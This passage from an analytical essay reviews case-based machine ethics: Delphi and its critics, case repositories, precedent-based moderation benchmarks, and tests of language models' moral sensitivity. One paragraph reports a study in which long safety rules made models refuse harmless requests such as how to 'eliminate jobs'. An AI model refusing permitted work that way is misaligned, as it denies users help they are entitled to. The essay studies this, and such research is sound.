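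For Delphi+, the researchers collected 78,131 questions from the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had crowdworkers correct the answers. These cases reduced the bias because the researchers had chosen them to fill known gaps.

They also built Delphi-Hybrid, which adds stated principles in the form of ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing and deceiving. The system rephrases a question, splits it into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part. It then adds the verdicts that follow from the rules, discards as few verdicts as it can to resolve conflicts between them, and takes a majority vote.

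Given "mass genocide for greater good", for example, Delphi approves of achieving a greater good but condemns mass genocide. The rule against killing supports the condemnation, and the final verdict is negative. Delphi-Hybrid did 3.7 points better than Delphi on difficult questions from the website but 2 points worse on the Norm Bank. The gain on difficult questions is modest, but a person can see which verdicts led to the answer and change a rule that causes mistakes.

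### Whose morality?

Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system that predicts people's moral judgments without prescribing what is right. They trace the idea to John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect people's judgments about many cases and look for the patterns behind them. They argue that learning from many people's views leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing principles would. They also say that they do not necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

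*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) rejects this defence. It argues that even a diverse and representative set of judgments would be useful only for descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe, and that a model that generates new moral judgments creates and reinforces norms whatever its builders intend. It also notes that the Delphi paper lists "judge" as the last stage of a machine-ethics system and suggests using Delphi to reason about equity and inclusion.

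The form of Delphi's answers supports the critics. Delphi gives verdicts such as "It's wrong." A descriptive system could have answered that, say, 70 percent of American crowdworkers would call the action wrong, which would show users whose opinion they were getting and how many people disagreed.

The human-rights test also goes beyond describing opinion, because it counts every denial of a right as an error. If the system were meant only to predict opinion, reproducing a prejudice that most crowdworkers shared would be correct. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that crowds have such prejudices. Their remedy is to correct the judgments with principles of justice, as in Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the method the Andersons borrowed for GenEth.

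Majority votes can also hide disagreement, because an answer that two of three people accept counts the same as one that all three accept. In some of the scoring, the researchers put actions that people consider good in the same category as actions they consider a matter of personal choice. They were more careful with the difficult questions from the website, having five people judge each one and reporting results for unanimous and divided questions separately. Even so, the majority's answer counted as correct when the five disagreed.

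Jiang and colleagues reply to sceptics that research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between people's moral systems. This is a good reason to expect agreement on clear cases, but it does not show that a three-to-two vote settles a disputed one. Crowdworkers also answer separately, with no chance to change their minds after hearing an objection, whereas Toulmin's commissioners discussed their cases before they agreed.

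### Reasons that people can check

A lawyer who doubts HYPO's argument can read the precedent it cites, and an ethicist who doubts a GenEth clause can examine the cases behind it. Trained weights are much harder to interpret. Guarini's small network has more than 200, and Delphi has 11 billion. Guarini used software that drew each case as a coloured cone to show 14 of the small network's 24 internal dimensions at once.

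Some of Delphi's answers suggest a reason, as when it labels throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. But these words are predictions of what a crowdworker would write, and they do not identify the training judgments that led to the verdict.

This makes it hard to challenge a verdict. A court can distinguish or overrule a precedent, but a person who disagrees with Delphi has no case to distinguish. Developers can add corrected examples and retrain the model, though this may also change other verdicts unintentionally. They also need grounds for deciding that a verdict is wrong. If the standard is what most crowdworkers think, someone with a better argument than the majority counts as mistaken until enough others are persuaded.

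Researchers have since used Delphi to steer characters in text-based games away from harmful actions and to make chatbots safer. Others now work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to represent a wider range of values in AI systems. Many people already ask general-purpose chatbots for help with decisions. These chatbots can give a plausible reason for a moral verdict, but that reason may not be what produced the verdict. Some newer systems have a language model retrieve stored cases before it answers, so the user can check those cases.

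## Language models guided by stored cases

When a language model consults stored cases, the judgments stay outside the model, so people can correct or delete a bad case without retraining it. Delphi, by contrast, learned its judgments during training, and they are encoded in its weights.

The usual alternative is to give the model a written policy. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann and Turk (2026) describe gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a developer's content policy to a post and explains its decision. They argue that a policy in a prompt cannot fully control what a model does. Caputo pairs case-based methods with Sunstein's account of analogy and compares models that follow written principles to Ronald Dworkin's judges, who look for the principles that make best sense of the law.

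### Building a case repository

In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to build such a case base. They worked at the University of Washington with a grant from OpenAI and tried the process on requests for legal advice.

1. They collected 33 seed cases, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit, a site where users run their own forums.
2. They held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, who discussed what kind of answer suited each question and which facts that depended on.
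3. They had GPT-4 write variants of a seed case by changing one of those facts.
4. They designed tasks in which crowdworkers rate possible answers to each case and repair variants that make no sense.

In one seed case, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of American users asks for a legal strategy. The company sells user data and shows advertisements. The experts wanted to know, among other things, where the game operates, whether children play it and whether the advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 wrote three variants on the last point, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect it but keep it to themselves, or collect it and share it with the company.

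Crowdworkers see five kinds of answer to each variant: a warning that the question breaks the rules, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, specific advice that cites laws, and a follow-up question. They rate how appropriate each answer is and how likely it is to harm them or anyone else who asks the same question.

Feng and colleagues call the experts' facts "dimensions", but unlike HYPO's dimensions, these do not specify which direction favours which answer. The ratings have to show whether data sharing calls for a more cautious answer. If crowdworkers accept specific advice in the first variant but only a refusal in the third, the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable advice lies somewhere between those variants. HYPO's hypotheticals were also meant to find such boundaries.

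Although lawyers choose the facts, the public rates the answers, and a crowdworker who doesn't know that American law gives children's data special protection may rate bad advice as harmless. The paper is a proposal, and Feng and colleagues did not test whether a model gives better answers with the case base than without it.

### From retrieval to a decision

In *Case Law Grounding*, two members of the team, Chen and Zhang (2023), ran such a test on a different task, using past decisions to moderate online comments and rate how toxic posts are. Their program first finds the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case's. It then gives GPT-4 Turbo the new case and one past case at a time, with the past decision, and the model labels each past case "relevant" or "not relevant". The program adopts the most common decision among the relevant cases. If there is a tie, it follows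 the closest of the tied cases.

One comment in their study invites readers to join a chat group for an online game and includes a link. The moderator must decide whether to keep or remove the comment. In this simplified example, only that comment is real, and the program retrieves five past cases instead of 15.

| Closeness | Past comment | Decision | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether the same game has a chat group | Kept | Not relevant |
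| 2 | Invites readers to another game's chat group, with a link | Removed | Relevant |
| 3 | Gives a link to a chat group because someone asked for it | Kept | Relevant |
| 4 | Advertises the writer's own video channel | Removed | Relevant |
| 5 | Reviews the game | Kept | Not relevant |

Two of the three relevant comments were removed, so the program removes the new one. If the program had counted all five, it would have kept the new comment. The model only chooses the precedents and never judges the new comment.

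A lawyer arguing for removal would distinguish the third case, because someone in that case had asked for the link. The program outvotes that case without explaining why it differs. It also has no equivalent of SIROCCO's rules for recognising that no stored case is close enough. If the model classifies all the retrieved cases as irrelevant, the program still follows the closest one, which here would mean keeping the comment based on a question about chat groups.

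### Precedents against written rules

Chen and Zhang compared this method with written rules, using GPT-4 Turbo and human participants. In the rules condition, participants and the model received a forum's published rules or, for toxicity, the guidelines for the original raters. Chen and Zhang judged accuracy against what the forum's moderators had done or the average rating a group had given a post. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents.

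| Intended judges | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators of a coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderators of a video games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderators of "Am I the Asshole", a forum about personal conflicts | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

All the gains are statistically significant except the two for "Am I the Asshole". Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, which may leave less for precedents to clarify.

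These are large improvements, but some rest on little data. The human result for the coronavirus forum comes from a single batch of ten comments, with about three people in each condition. The toxicity comparison also favours precedents, because each group of raters had its own precedents but both shared the same written guidelines, which could not convey how the groups differed. A rulebook written from each group's past ratings would have been a stronger baseline.

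For people, much of the gain in accuracy came from the vote. After choosing the relevant precedents, participants also gave their own decision, which did not have to follow them. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. The exception was again "Am I the Asshole", where they were 20 points more accurate. Chen and Zhang could not test free decisions with GPT-4 Turbo because the precedents did not all fit into one prompt.

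Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave models several precedents at once. They tested Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text as language models do but return a choice and a probability instead of writing an answer. The models decided whether a post broke a rule and, if so, which one. They received either all the written rules alone or those rules plus the five most similar past cases. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers.

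| Test | Jev, rules | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit forums | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Reddit test set, many forums | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Because this comparison holds the rules fixed, the precedents are the likely cause of Jev's gains. Laya gained little on Reddit, so stored cases do not help every model. Jev's Reddit score of 53.6 percent is weak, since half of the comments broke no rule and a program that flagged no comments would score 50 percent.

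On the Facebook test, Mazzoni and Failla also gave Jev the precedents without any written rules. They replaced each policy's name with an arbitrary code, which showed when two old sentences broke the same policy but not which policy it was. Jev scored 52.5 percent, slightly more than the 50.9 percent it scored with the real names. It can evidently copy the label of a similar case even when the label's meaning is hidden. Copying labels is enough to match past moderators on familiar material, but it gives no reason to expect a good decision on a new kind of post.

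A system could leave hard cases to people if its confidence were a reliable guide to its accuracy. On posts from the social network Bluesky, Jev had at least 80 percent confidence in 72 percent of its answers, and 94 percent of those were right. On the Reddit test set, it had that much confidence in 41 percent of its answers, but only 68 percent of those were right, so a forum that used them without human review would get about a third of those decisions wrong.

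Cases can also supplement rules about what a chatbot should refuse. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a long, detailed set of safety rules with a few simple rules and some illustrative cases, using small and mid-sized open models. With the long rules in the prompt, all three models became less helpful on harmless requests, such as a question about how to "eliminate jobs" at a company. The short rules with cases were better at preventing harmful answers. When the researchers trained two of the models on reasoning of each kind, the version with cases was both safer and more helpful. However, the version with cases also had fewer rules, which may explain part of the benefit. The study also scored answers for harm and helpfulness, not for agreement with a chosen group of judges.

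### Noticing what matters

Truth-Teller relied on the people who encoded a dilemma to identify what mattered in it. A system that retrieves plain text skips the encoding but still needs a way to identify the facts that matter. Chen and Zhang's prompt defines a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one, which leaves the model to decide which similarities count. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) includes both Washington projects among methods inspired by legal analogy, but cautions that AI systems cannot yet make the complex normative judgments this kind of reasoning requires.

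Few tests examine whether a language model can find the morally relevant facts for itself. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Almost all used scenarios in which the writer had already selected and highlighted these facts. Only one gave models a stream of unfiltered information to sift, and only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. Fifty-two papers compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' verdicts, but a model can match those verdicts without being able to find the relevant facts.

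*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested the skill directly in two experiments first released in 2025. In the first experiment, six models read 12 scenarios from published research. They had to list the morally relevant facts, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. Twenty-two lay people did the same for three scenarios each, and the researchers kept their best answer to each scenario. Another 590 people then compared the models' and lay people's answers in pairs.

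The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios. The researchers removed morally loaded words and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Professional philosophers answered too. The table converts the published scores into the expected share of comparisons in which assessors would prefer a model's list of relevant facts to the lay answer. "Even" means the difference was not statistically significant.

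| | Standard scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | Even |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | Even |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | Even | Even |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Even | 45% |
| Philosophers | – | Even |

Four models beat the lay answers on the standard scenarios, but none did on the new ones. Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests may overestimate models because the hardest part of the task is already done in the scenario. This fits their other results, since no model did significantly worse than lay people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion on the new scenarios. But the models may also have done better on the standard scenarios because those were in their training data, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

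The differences are modest, and the comparison used the best of several lay answers but only the first answer from each model. The philosophers' result is also puzzling. Either training in ethics does not help people notice what matters in everyday dilemmas, or lay assessors do not reward what it adds.

These six models are now old. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), largely the same team, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, tested eight newer ones: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Each model listed the relevant facts in 1,000 short scenarios, then repeated the task with irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated chat added. A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, well above the 0.57 to 0.69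 for lists from unrelated scenarios.

This is good evidence that noise does not completely disrupt current models, but weaker evidence that they notice everything important. Suppose a model lists five facts for the clean scenario and drops one of them in the noisy version. If the other four have close counterparts that score 0.9 and the best match for the missing one scores 0.6, the average is still 0.84, even though the missing fact could be the one that should decide the case. Kilov and colleagues themselves point out that a model giving the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable.

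The newer scenarios were also easier in one respect, because the researchers favoured those whose wording most clearly expressed a moral theme. The 2025 experiment had removed such wording. The researchers did not compare the newer models with people, so it is unknown whether these models would now beat the lay answers on the harder scenarios.

A model may also list the right facts and still let irrelevant ones affect its verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories, such as one about a foul smell, in front of moral questions. In ambiguous dilemmas, the stories shifted the choices of four models, including GPT-4.1, by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points. In clear cases, unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the action that followed moral rules. Three of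 the four models were very small, and in these dilemmas the models had to answer immediately, while the eight newer models could reason at length. Irrelevant details may well affect the larger models of 2026 less, but the fact that a model lists the same facts consistently does not prove this.

### Who selects the cases and judges

Feng and colleagues propose a process in which researchers choose the seed cases, experts choose what to vary and crowdworkers judge the answers. The experts came from the United States and Britain, and the researchers want later workshops to include people who know non-Western legal systems. They think a case makes a poor precedent if people have no firm view about it. Leaving out such cases is sensible when nobody cares about the outcome, but it could make a community's opinions look more settled than they are. Feng and colleagues suggest tools for recording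 uncertainty and finding consensus when people firmly disagree about a case, but they give no rule for combining the ratings.

For Reddit, Chen and Zhang use the decisions of a forum's moderators as the standard. As they acknowledge, these decisions do not always match what users expect, so a program that follows them could reproduce a practice that many members dislike. For toxicity, they average each group's ratings and round to a whole number. If two people in a group rate a post 1 and two rate it 5, the case base stores a 3, which nobody chose. They do keep separate precedents for people who have been targets of toxic posts and people who have not, which preserves disagreement between those groups. They could not find enough people who had never seen toxic posts to build a case base for them.

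Mazzoni and Failla removed contradictory labels before their tests. They also excluded 175 sentences that broke more than one Facebook policy, because the models could choose only one. These exclusions make the scores easier to interpret, but a working moderation system cannot discard the posts on which its moderators disagreed. Mazzoni and Failla warn that retrieved precedents may reproduce past inconsistency and bias, and that showing where a precedent came from exposes these problems but does not solve them.

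*PolicyCraft* (2024) presents a web tool that makes such disagreements part of writing the rules. Members of a community, such as a university class, vote on whether a particular case should be allowed, regardless of the current policy, and discuss their votes. They then use the cases to criticise and revise the policy. This requires more agreement than storing verdicts, because the members have to settle on the wording of a rule. Unlike a count of past decisions, it also lets the losing side explain why a case is different.
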